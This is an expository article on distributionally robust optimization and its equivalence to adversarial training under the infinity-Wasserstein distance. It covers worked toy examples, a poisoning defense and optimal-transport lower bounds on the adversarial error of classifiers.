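# Distributionally robust optimization and its relation to adversarial training

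## Adversarial training, distributionally robust optimization and the distances they use

Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) are ways of fitting a statistical model so that it still works on data somewhat worse than its training data. Adversarial training comes from machine learning, where researchers developed it to defend against small, deliberate changes to a model's inputs. DRO comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning decisions, where planners rarely know the probabilities on which a good plan depends. Both methods minimize the worst-case loss instead of the average loss. Adversarial training takes the worst case over small changes to each example separately, while DRO takes it over a set of probability distributions.

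### Ordinary training and adversarial examples

Both methods modify a standard recipe, empirical risk minimization (ERM). Suppose there are n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and yᵢ is its label. A model has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model with those parameters does on one example. ERM chooses the parameters with the smallest average loss:

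minimize over θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

In classification, the loss people care about is usually the error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods cannot use it because almost any small change in θ leaves it unchanged. Networks therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. An attack that maximizes the surrogate loss does not necessarily cause the most errors.

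The training set defines an empirical distribution Pₙ, which gives each of the n examples probability 1/n. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) minimizes the expected loss under Pₙ. With many independent examples, Pₙ resembles the distribution P that produced them, so a low average loss under Pₙ suggests a low average loss under P. This inference is weaker when there are few examples, and it fails when future data come from a distribution other than P.

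It also gives no protection against someone who deliberately chooses the inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described such examples for neural networks in 2014, and researchers have since kept developing new attacks and new defenses against them. The problem is still open. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that even well-trained models and certified defenses remain fragile under different attacks, common image corruptions and shifts in the data.

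### The two objectives

Adversarial training simulates the attacker during training. Its objective is

minimize over θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ; x̃, yᵢ) : d(x̃, xᵢ) ≤ ε }

Here d is a distance between inputs, ε is the radius of the attack, and x̃ is any input within ε of the original xᵢ. For images, d is typically either the largest change to any single pixel value or the Euclidean distance. The attacker solves the inner maximization, leaving the label yᵢ unchanged, and the learner solves the outer minimization. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, call this attacker a pointwise adversary. It can move each input by up to ε, regardless of how far it moves the others. For a fixed model, the expected loss under such an attacker is the adversarial risk.

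The inner maximum is the hard part to compute. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Practitioners therefore use approximations. The one that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method, treats the loss as linear near xᵢ and shifts every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger versions take several smaller steps. Training then updates θ on the altered inputs. The loss an approximate attack finds can't exceed the true maximum, so a model may look more robust against the training attack than it is.

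DRO has this objective:

minimize over θ:  sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] : Q ∈ U }

U is the uncertainty set, which operations researchers also call the ambiguity set. Each Q in U is a distribution over input-label pairs, and E_Q[ℓ] is the model's expected loss when the data follow Q. The supremum, written "sup", works like a maximum but also covers cases where the adversary can approach a worst value without reaching it. The learner commits to θ first, and the adversary then picks the worst Q for that θ.

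A common choice of U is a ball containing every distribution within some radius of Pₙ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes for Wasserstein balls (defined below). A radius of zero leaves only Pₙ and gives ERM. A radius as large as the greatest distance between any two possible data points gives classical robust optimization, because the ball then includes the distribution that puts all its probability on the single worst point. U can also be a set other than a ball, such as all mixtures of a few predefined groups of people or images.

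A ball around Pₙ is also useful when there is no attacker. If the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution P, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on the loss under P. Staib and Jegelka found DRO attractive for this reason, since it was unclear how well robustness on the training set would generalize to perturbed test data.

### Couplings and Wasserstein distances

Defining a ball around a distribution requires a distance between distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) compares two distributions to two piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, specifying how much sand moves from each origin to each destination. Formally, a coupling π of P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (z, z′) in which z on its own follows P and z′ on its own follows Q. When both distributions have finitely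 many points, π is a table of nonnegative numbers whose row sums are P's probabilities and whose column sums are Q's.

For any order p of at least 1, the p-Wasserstein distance is

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over π of E_π[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p)

That is, take the average p-th power of the distance moved, choose the plan that makes this average smallest, and take the p-th root. The infinity-Wasserstein distance W∞ drops the average and uses the longest move in the plan:

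W∞(P, Q) = min over π of the largest d(z, z′) that occurs under π

The fully precise definition ignores moves whose total probability is zero.

For example, let P put probability 1/2 at each of 0 and 1 on the number line, and let Q put probability 1/2 at each of 1 and 3. One transport plan moves the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 1 to 3. Another leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 3.

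| Plan | Average move | Root-mean-square move | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 and 1 → 3 | 1.5 | √2.5 ≈ 1.58 | 2 |
| 0 → 3, with 1 staying put | 1.5 | √4.5 ≈ 2.12 | 3 |
| Distance (best plan) | W₁ = 1.5 | W₂ ≈ 1.58 | W∞ = 2 |

Every other coupling blends these two. If a share s of the mass follows the first plan, the average move is 1.5 for every s, while the mean squared move is 4.5 − 2s, which is smallest at s = 1, where it equals 2.5. Two medium moves and one long one are therefore equally good under W₁. The medium moves are better under W₂, because squaring gives long moves more weight, and under W∞, because it counts only the longest move.

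The distances in the bottom row increase from left to right. Kuhn and colleagues show that, in general, W_p never decreases as p grows and tends to W∞. A W∞ ball of radius ε therefore lies inside every W_p ball of the same radius, so an adversary confined to the W_p ball can do at least as much harm as one confined to the W∞ ball.

The extra harm that a W₂ ball allows over a W∞ ball of the same radius is easiest to see when only a little mass moves. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, takes a unit mass at 0 and moves a fraction t of it to 1, which gives W_p = t^(1/p) for finite p. With t = 0.01, W₁ = 0.01 and W₂ = 0.1, but W∞ = 1, because W∞ does not depend on how much mass moves, as long as some does. A W₂ ball of radius 0.1 therefore lets an adversary move 1% of the examples by one unit, whereas a W∞ ball of the same radius lets it move every example, but by at most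 0.1.

Papers define the radius differently. Sinha and colleagues usually bound the average squared distance by ρ without taking the square root, so their ρ corresponds to ε² when ε is a radius in W₂. For example, their ρ = 0.01 corresponds to ε = 0.1.

### Keeping the labels fixed

In supervised learning each data point is a pair z = (x, y), so the distance has to state a price for changing the label as well as the input. Most work that connects DRO to adversarial attacks uses a label-preserving cost:

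c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = d(x, x′) if y = y′, and infinity if y ≠ y′

For W_p, the finite part of the cost becomes d(x, x′)^p. A plan that relabels any share of the data has infinite transport cost, so it is excluded from every ball of finite radius. The adversary can therefore move only inputs, and the proportion of each label in Q is the same as in Pₙ.

An infinite transport cost for changing labels matches the threat, because someone who tampers with a photograph controls the pixels but not what it shows. If the cost were low, the adversary's best move would often be to leave a confidently classified picture of a cat unaltered and label it a dog. This would produce a very large loss, and a model trained on such pairs would learn to hedge against wrong labels instead of altered inputs. A finite cost makes sense where wrong labels are the actual concern. Sinha and colleagues note that infinite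 costs can also confine the attack to part of the input, such as a small fixed region of an image.

Adversarial training relies on the assumption that the original label still fits the altered input. This seems safe for tiny ε. But if the radius is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into a legible 8, the assumption is false, and the objective penalizes the model for correctly classifying the image as an 8.

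### f-divergences: changing weights

An f-divergence measures how unevenly Q reweights P. It is the average under P of f(r), where r is the ratio of Q's probability to P's at each point and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(r) = r log r, and the chi-square divergence uses f(r) = (r − 1)².

If Q gives probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 to two points that were equally likely, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the chi-square divergence is ½(0.5)² + ½(−0.5)² = 0.25 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 0.13. Neither divergence depends on where the points are, whereas W₁ is a quarter of the distance between them.

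If the weights instead stay equal and both points shift by 0.001, every Wasserstein distance is 0.001, but the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences are infinite because Q has mass where P has none. Gao and Kleywegt, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), consider this a defect because a ball defined by such a divergence leaves out many relevant distributions. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, observe that this makes these balls unusable for adversarial robustness, since an adversarial example is a new point and the distributions in these balls put no mass on new points.

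A Wasserstein adversary moves examples, while an f-divergence adversary leaves them in place and changes their weights. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, can be an exception. It is an f-divergence with f(r) = ½|r − 1|, but Kuhn and colleagues show that it is also a transport cost, equal to 1 for any move regardless of length. In its general form, it lets the adversary put mass on new points. Much of the DRO literature allows only distributions on the original points, and under that restriction a total variation adversary can only reweight examples.

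### A four-point dataset

We can work out each kind of worst case by hand using four examples on the number line. Their inputs are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 3.0, each with the label "positive" and weight 1/4. The distance between two inputs is their absolute difference, and the cost is label-preserving. A fixed classifier outputs "positive" exactly when x is above 0. It classifies all four examples correctly, so its ordinary error is 0.

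Classifiers with thresholds at 0.19 and −5 would also have an error of 0. Ordinary error is therefore the same for all three classifiers, even though the margin to the nearest example is 0.01 with the threshold at 0.19 and 5.2 with the threshold at −5.

### How the two fields met

Distributionally robust optimization is older than adversarial training and comes from operations research. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who must choose how much stock to buy knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order that does best under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed dropping probabilities altogether and planning for the worst parameter values in a given set. This approach became known as robust optimization, and it attracted little interest until Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, El Ghaoui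 and others revived it in the late 1990s.

Robust optimization was too cautious because it treats far-fetched values in the uncertainty set the same as likely ones. DRO also optimizes for the worst case, but over a set of distributions. Early work, up to an influential paper by Delage and Ye in 2010, mostly defined this set by moments such as means and variances. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions even when there is plenty of data to rule them out. From about 2013, researchers turned to balls around the empirical distribution, which can shrink as data accumulate. They defined these balls mainly with f-divergences at first, then increasingly with Wasserstein distances.

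Machine learning researchers also arrived at robust optimization, starting from adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method for generating these perturbations in 2015. That same year, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban recognized that training against them is a robust optimization problem, and Madry and colleagues adopted this formulation in 2017. Wasserstein DRO had a developed theory by then, but its exact reformulations covered only a limited class of convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

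Two papers closed much of that gap in 2017. Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard limit on Wasserstein distance with a penalty for moving data. This gave them a training procedure for networks with smooth losses that took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training methods of the time. In parallel work, Staib and Jegelka proved that for the same ε, a Wasserstein adversary of any order increases the loss at least as much as a pointwise adversary, and by the same amount when the order is infinite.

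## Why pointwise adversarial training is robustness over an infinity-Wasserstein ball

The theorem that Staib and Jegelka proved in 2017 concerns one fixed model. Take any parameters θ, any distribution P of input-label pairs, any radius ε and any order p from 1 to infinity. Then

E_P[ max { ℓ(θ; x̃, y) : d(x̃, x) ≤ ε } ]  ≤  sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] : W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε }

with equality when p is infinite. The left side is the adversarial risk, and the right side is the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of the same radius. Both sides must use the same distance d between inputs, and the adversary must leave the labels alone. P can be the empirical distribution Pₙ of the training set or the unknown distribution behind it.

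### The proof

For the inequality, let T(x, y) be the worst input within ε of x, and let Q̂ be the distribution obtained by moving every example to its worst input while keeping its label. The model's expected loss under Q̂ is then the adversarial risk. These moves form a transport plan from P to Q̂, and none is longer than ε, so the average p-th power of the distance moved is at most ε^p. Any better plan would only make the Wasserstein distance smaller, so W_p(P, Q̂) ≤ ε. Q̂ therefore lies in the ball, and the worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least the adversarial risk. The same plan works for p = ∞, since its longest move is at most ε.

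Equality at p = ∞ also requires the reverse inequality. Let Q be any distribution with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε. Then some coupling of P and Q moves mass farther than ε with probability zero. When it moves mass from x to x′, the label stays the same and x′ is within ε of x, so the loss at x′ is at most the largest loss within ε of x. Averaging over all the mass shows that E_Q[ℓ] is at most the adversarial risk. Splitting one example among several destinations doesn't help the adversary, because the average loss over the destinations can't exceed the largest of them.

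The reverse argument fails for finite p. For instance, a bound on W₂ limits only the mean squared distance that mass moves, so some mass can travel farther than ε and reach points with higher loss.

Because the equality holds for every θ, adversarial training and DRO over the W∞ ball have the same objective function, and therefore the same minimizers and minimum value. This does not require the loss to be convex in θ or x. For finite p, the worst-case loss over the W_p ball is only an upper bound on the adversarial risk, and the two training problems generally have different solutions.

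The equality is between exact maxima, so an approximate gradient attack underestimates both sides by the same amount.

Other papers formulate the same adversary differently. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) describes adversarial training as a dual of DRO over a W∞ ball, where one search over distributions becomes n separate searches over points. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, replace the ball with a transport cost subtracted from the adversary's payoff. If that cost is zero for moves up to ε and infinite for longer ones, the result is again the pointwise adversary. They use this version to study how the lowest achievable adversarial risk varies across random samples.

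### The four points at a radius of 0.5

Take the four-point dataset again, with the classifier that outputs "positive" above 0. With ε = 0.5, the pointwise adversary has these options:

| Input | Inputs within 0.5 | Can the adversary cause an error? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | No |
| 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | No |

One example in four can cross the threshold, so the adversarial error is 0.25.

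The calculation over the W∞ ball gives the same number. If Q is within 0.5 of the dataset in W∞, any mass Q has at or below 0 must have come from a data point no more than 0.5 away. The only such point is 0.2, which has weight 1/4, so the error under Q is at most 0.25. Moving the point at 0.2 to −0.1 and leaving the others in place achieves this bound.

The adversary never uses the allowance of the point at 3.0. Moving the point at 0.6 only 0.1 past the limit would cause a second error, but the adversary can't transfer allowance from one point to another, as it could in a Wasserstein ball with finite p.

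Adversarial error also distinguishes the three classifiers, which ordinary error could not do. At ε = 0.5, an adversary can move the points at 0.2 and 0.6 across a threshold at 0.19, so the adversarial error is 0.5. With the threshold at −5, the adversarial error is 0.

### Four definitions of the adversary

The proof took two things for granted: that each ball contains a worst input, and that the worst-case loss has a well-defined average. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that neglecting such questions has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work. They compare four adversaries from the literature:

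- Set expansion. Here the adversarial error is the probability that an input lies within ε of some point that the model gets wrong. In other words, the region of errors grows outward by ε, and the risk is the probability of the larger region. For a general loss, the counterpart is the expected supremum over the ball around each input.
- Transport maps. The adversary follows a fixed rule that sends each input of a given class to one other input, at most ε away.
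- Markov kernels. The rule can be random, so the adversary may send the same input to several places with chosen probabilities, all within ε.
- W∞ balls. The adversary replaces the input distribution of each class with any distribution within ε of it in W∞.

The risk under transport maps is at most the risk under Markov kernels, which is at most the risk under W∞ balls. The first inequality holds because a transport map is a Markov kernel that always makes the same choice. The second holds because a Markov kernel defines a coupling with no move longer than ε, so the distribution it produces is in the W∞ ball.

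Set expansion is harder to place in this chain because its risk may be undefined. On a continuous space, a distribution normally assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which are the sets built from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Pydi and Jog prove that expanding a Borel set by ε can give a set that isn't Borel. They use the known fact that a square contains Borel sets whose projection onto one side is not Borel. They take such a set in a square of side 2ε and bend the square into a half-cylinder of radius ε. Each point on the cylinder's axis is then exactly ε from the half-circle of points around it and farther from the rest of the surface. The part of the axis covered by the expanded set is therefore exactly the bent set's projection onto the axis. Since that projection is not Borel, the expanded set can't be Borel either.

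The repair is to extend each distribution to the analytic sets, a wider family that always contains the expansion of a Borel set. This extension exists and is unique. Pydi and Jog then prove that for the error rate of a two-class classifier with a Borel decision region, set expansion, transport maps and W∞ balls all give the same risk. For general losses on Euclidean space, the expected supremum equals the worst case over the W∞ ball whenever the loss is Lebesgue measurable in x, a condition met by any function one could write down in practice. Where no worst input exists, their proof uses a rule that chooses, at every point, an input whose loss is within δ of the supremum, and then lets δ shrink to zero.

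They prove that all four risks agree if the loss is also upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that it never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of inputs, because a worst input then exists. Cross-entropy on a network with continuous activations, including ReLUs, meets this condition because it is continuous in the input. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) proves the equality directly for input-label pairs, under the stronger assumption that the loss is continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks.

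Measurability matters little for a finite training set, because the average is a finite sum and always exists. But the closed expansion, a common shortcut that some papers use to avoid measurability problems, can give a wrong answer there. It also includes points whose distance to the error region is exactly ε, even if no point of the region is that close. If the four-point classifier also outputs "positive" at 0 and ε = 0.2, the errors are the points strictly below 0. A perturbation of at most 0.2 can move the example at 0.2 to 0 but no further, so the true adversarial error is 0, whereas the closed expansion gives 0.25. Pydi and Jog show that the two agree when the class distributions have densities, but a finite dataset has no density.

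### What breaks the equivalence

Suppose the adversary can change labels, and that changing a point's label adds a finite amount κ to the distance it moves. Since W∞ does not depend on how much mass moves, the adversary can relabel the whole dataset if κ is at most ε. In the four-point example with κ = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, it relabels every point "negative" and the error rate rises from 0.25 to 1. If κ is greater than ε, no relabeling fits in the ball, so a finite κ has the same effect as an infinite one. This holds only for W∞, because in a ball with finite p the adversary can always relabel a small share of the data, however large the finite κ is.

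Setting the distance between points with different labels to infinity also fixes the class proportions, so the equivalence covers changes to the inputs but not changes in how common each class is.

The ground metric matters just as much. Suppose an attacker can change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image (a small color photograph with 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1) by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The image can then move by up to 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 in Euclidean distance. A Euclidean W∞ ball of radius 0.031 is therefore far too small to contain all the attacks. A ball of radius 1.74 contains them all, but it also allows changes the attacker can't make, such as turning a black pixel white, so training against it minimizes only an upper bound on the risk under the original attack.

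### Training on poisoned data

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses the equivalence to defend against tampering with the training data. The attacker slightly alters the inputs of training examples but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels can't reveal the tampering. A model trained on the altered examples does badly on clean data.

Let P be the clean distribution and P̂ the poisoned one, with W∞(P, P̂) ≤ ε. Distance is symmetric, so P also lies in the ball of radius ε around P̂. For any model, then,

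E_P[ℓ]  ≤  sup { E_Q[ℓ] : W∞(P̂, Q) ≤ ε }  =  adversarial risk on P̂

The first step holds because P is one of the candidates for Q, and the second follows from the equivalence theorem. Adversarial training on poisoned data thus minimizes an upper bound on the ordinary loss on clean data that the learner never sees.

Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with six attacks that changed pixel values by at most 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, where random guessing would score 10%.

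| Training method | Clean training set | Six poisoned training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 9.4% to 61.4% |
| With random noise | 94.3% | 10.5% to 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 85.2% | 82.8% to 86.7% |

One attack added the same random pattern to every image of a class. The ordinary network scored 10.1%, apparently because it learned the patterns and ignored the pictures, while adversarial training scored 84.6%. When the data isn't poisoned, adversarial training lowers accuracy by more than nine points.

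The bound holds only if the defender's radius is at least the attacker's. A smaller radius may leave P outside the ball, and a larger one makes the bound loose. In practice, the defense seems to work even when its radius is too small for the bound to apply. Against Euclidean attacks of radius 0.5, it did best with a training radius between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack.

Another of their experiments shows that the choice of metric matters. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half is enough to identify the class. Ordinary networks rely on the digit alone, so their accuracy falls to about 49% when the digit is random, no better than guessing between two classes. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 on every pixel, and accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%. Tao and colleagues instead treated the digit as the poison,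 allowing any change to it and none to the photograph, and accuracy with random digits rose to between 89% and 91%.

### Does the ball contain the true distribution?

The poisoning bound holds because the clean distribution lies in the ball by assumption. Staib and Jegelka hoped for a similar bound in ordinary learning. If the true distribution P is within ε₁ of the training sample Pₙ, then by the triangle inequality every distribution within ε₂ of P is within ε₁ + ε₂ of Pₙ. Training at radius ε₁ + ε₂ would then bound the adversarial risk at radius ε₂ on unseen data. They add that P will be within any given distance of Pₙ once the sample is large enough.

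Under the label-preserving cost this is almost never literally true. If two classes are equally common, a random sample of 1,000 contains exactly 500 of each only about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise the class proportions of Pₙ and P differ, and the distance between them is infinite. Comparing the input distributions class by class avoids this, but W∞ can still be large. Suppose a class has two equally common clusters one unit apart, with 510 sample points in one and 490 in the other. Turning the sample into the true distribution requires moving 1% of the mass across the gap, so W∞ is at least 1. A larger sample doesn't help unless the proportions match exactly.

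Even without gaps, the distance shrinks very slowly in high dimension. García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, consider a distribution on a bounded, connected region whose density stays between two positive constants. In dimension D ≥ 3, they prove that with high probability

W∞(P, Pₙ) ≤ C (ln n / n)^(1/D)

where C doesn't depend on n, and that no faster rate is possible. The root comes from how space fills up. If P is in a W∞ ball of radius ε around the sample, essentially every possible input must be within ε of some training example, and the number of examples needed for that grows like (1/ε)^D.

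Images don't fill their 3,072 dimensions, so the relevant D is smaller. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite estimates of about 13 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for the much larger ImageNet collection. If we ignore C and measure distance in units of the region's size, the formula gives 0.52 for MNIST's 60,000 training images and 0.72 for CIFAR-10's 50,000. Halving the CIFAR-10 figure would take about nine trillion images. These numbers are rough because real images need not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but typical attack radii are far smaller.

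Finite p improves the rate only by a logarithmic factor, and Liu and colleagues find that training over such balls leads to robust overfitting, as adversarial training does. After a certain point, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, accuracy on attacked test data falls as training continues. They attribute this to the difference between Pₙ and P, which the ball does not account for. To correct it, they also let the adversary change the distribution within a Kullback-Leibler radius, and they prove that the enlarged set contains P with high probability if this radius is large enough. The required radius grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the data. They consider the condition practical because the data have low intrinsic dimension, but this seems optimistic. Covering a 13-dimensional unit cube with balls of radius 0.1, measured by the largest coordinate change,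 takes 5¹³, or 1.2 billion, balls. With 60,000 examples, the Kullback-Leibler radius would have to exceed 75,000, which excludes almost no distribution.

Adversarial training can still generalize when P is outside the ball, since containment is only one way to guarantee it. A more direct check is to measure the adversarial error of an already fixed model on new test examples. This error is an average, so its sampling error doesn't depend on the dimension. If the attack finds the true worst case for each image, 10,000 test images give an estimate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

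## The lowest adversarial error any classifier can reach

The equivalence with the W∞ ball holds for each classifier separately, so it doesn't determine the lowest adversarial error any classifier can reach. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives this minimum exactly for two classes and shows that it depends only on the data and the attack. The derivation starts from a simple observation. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are so similar that an adversary can turn both into the same third picture. Any classifier, regardless of its size or how long it was trained, must give that picture a single label, so it gets at least one of the two attacked examples wrong.

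If an adversary can move each input by up to ε, it can move two inputs to the same point if and only if they are at most 2ε apart, since both can then reach the midpoint. Two examples are in conflict if they have different classes and the adversary can move them to the same point.

### A transport cost between two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues turn conflicts into a transport cost that takes only two values:

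c_ε(x, x′) = 0 if d(x, x′) ≤ 2ε, and 1 otherwise

In the previous section, transport plans carried the data onto the adversary's version of the data. Here a plan carries the distribution P_A of class A onto the distribution P_B of class B. Let C_ε(P_A, P_B) be the lowest average cost of any plan, which is the share of each class that even the best plan can't pair with conflicting examples. If the two classes are equally likely, then

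C_ε(P_A, P_B) = 1 − 2 × (minimum adversarial error)

The minimum is over all measurable classifiers, so no neural network can have a lower adversarial error. At ε = 0, the transport cost equals the total variation distance, and the formula gives the Bayes error, the lowest error possible without an adversary.

The lower bound follows from the best plan, which puts a share 1 − C_ε of the data into conflicting pairs. Any classifier errs on at least one member of each pair, so its error is at least ½(1 − C_ε).

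It remains to find a classifier that does this well. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof than the original, using Strassen's theorem:

C_ε(P_A, P_B) = sup { P_A(S) − P_B(S^{2ε}) : S closed }

where S^{2ε} contains every point within 2ε of S. Class A examples in S conflict only with class B examples in S^{2ε}, so any excess of the former over the latter stays unpaired. According to Strassen's theorem, the best choice of S accounts for all the unpaired mass. Now let a classifier output "A" within ε of S and "B" everywhere else. The adversary can't push a class A example out of this region if it starts in S, and it can push a class B example in only from S^{2ε}. The adversarial error is therefore at most ½[1 − P_A(S) + P_B(S^{2ε})], which for the best S equals the lower bound.

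Pydi and Jog also show that the minimum error is 1/2, the same as random guessing, exactly when W∞(P_A, P_B) ≤ 2ε. Wasserstein distances of finite order p give only a weaker result, a lower bound on the minimum error of ½[1 − (W_p(P_A, P_B)/2ε)^p].

### Matching eight points

For a finite dataset, computing the bound is a matching problem. Given k examples from each of the two classes, one computes all k² distances between the classes and keeps the pairs that are at most 2ε apart. A maximum matching is the largest set of these pairs that uses no example twice. If it has m pairs, the minimum adversarial error is m/(2k).

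Suppose class A has examples at 0, 1, 2 and 5 on the number line, class B has examples at 0.8, 3, 6 and 9, and ε = 0.55. An example from A conflicts with an example from B if the distance between them is at most 2ε = 1.1. These distances are shown in bold.

| | B at 0.8 | B at 3 | B at 6 | B at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | **0.8** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| A at 1 | **0.2** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| A at 2 | 1.2 | **1** | 4 | 7 |
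| A at 5 | 4.2 | 2 | **1** | 4 |

Two of the four conflicts involve the point at 0.8, so a matching can contain at most three pairs, such as 1 with 0.8, 2 with 3, and 5 with 6. Every classifier therefore makes at least three errors on the eight points, an adversarial error of at least 3/8. The transport cost is 1/4 because one of the four points in each class stays unpaired, and this agrees with 1 − 2 × 3/8.

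A classifier that outputs "A" below 7 and "B" above it reaches this minimum. It misclassifies the class B points at 0.8, 3 and 6 but classifies the other five points correctly under any attack. The König–Egerváry theorem guarantees that we can always choose examples to give up in this way, because the smallest set containing at least one example from every conflict has as many examples as a maximum matching has pairs. Once a classifier gives up the examples in that set, no conflicts remain among the rest.

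The example also shows why robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. All eight points are distinct, so some classifier gets every one right when there is no attack. But a classifier with only three adversarial errors must make one of them at 0.8, because resolving the same conflicts with errors at 0 and 1 would take two errors instead of one. It must then output "A" everywhere within 0.55 of 1, which includes 0.8, so it gets that point wrong even without an attack. Every classifier with the lowest adversarial error therefore has an ordinary error of at least 1/8.

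The W₁ distance between these two classes is 2.7, which makes the finite-order bound negative and therefore useless here. The W∞ distance is 4, so the minimum error reaches 1/2 at ε = 2.

### Gaussian classes

Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the case of two equally likely Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. In one dimension, with means 2 and −2 and unit variance, the best classifier without an adversary predicts the class from the sign of x. Its error is Φ(−2), or about 2.3%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

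With ε = 0.5, an adversary can shift each class by 0.5 towards the other. The shifted classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5, and no classifier can tell them apart with an error below Φ(−1.5), or about 6.7%. The adversary can make the sign classifier err only on examples that start on the wrong side of zero or within 0.5 of it. The sign classifier's adversarial error is therefore exactly Φ(−1.5), so both the classifier and the attack are optimal.

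The same argument works in any dimension if the attack uses the norm that matches the covariance, ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v):

minimum adversarial error = Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)) for ε ≤ ‖μ‖

and 1/2 for larger ε. In this case, one linear classifier is optimal for every radius.

When the norms differ, the best classifier depends on ε. Suppose the noise has unit variance in every coordinate and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε. It can then erase any coordinate whose mean is at most ε in absolute value, by shifting both classes to zero there. Take one coordinate with mean 1 and a hundred with mean 0.2, and set ε = 0.2:

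| Classifier | Ordinary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (uses all coordinates) | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Best under attack (uses only the coordinate with mean 1) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

Together, the weak coordinates carry most of the information about the class, but the attack can remove all of that information. Bhagoji and colleagues see this as one source of "non-robust features", which help classify ordinary data but fail under attack.

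### An attack chosen before the classifier

The adversary in the one-dimensional Gaussian example didn't need to see the classifier. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog prove that knowing it never gives an optimal adversary an advantage, as long as the learner may use any decision region. Let the adversary first commit to distributions q_A and q_B, and let the learner then choose the best classifier for them. For equally likely classes the learner's error is the Bayes error of the pair, ½[1 − TV(q_A, q_B)], where TV is the total variation distance. Their minimax theorem is

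minimum adversarial error = sup { Bayes error of (q_A, q_B) : W∞(P_A, q_A) ≤ ε and W∞(P_B, q_B) ≤ ε }

The right side can't be larger than the left, because the learner does at least as well when it moves second. Equality follows from the optimal transport plan between the classes. The adversary moves both members of each conflicting pair to their midpoint, where the classes become indistinguishable, and leaves everything else in place. The total variation distance between the two resulting distributions is then the unpaired share, C_ε.

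In the eight-point example, the adversary moves the points at 0.8 and 1 to 0.9, those at 2 and 3 to 2.5, and those at 5 and 6 to 5.5. Class A then has points at 0, 0.9, 2.5 and 5.5, and class B has points at 0.9, 2.5, 5.5 and 9. The total variation distance between the two classes is 1/4, so the Bayes error is 3/8, as before. Even a classifier chosen with full knowledge of this attack cannot have a lower error against it.

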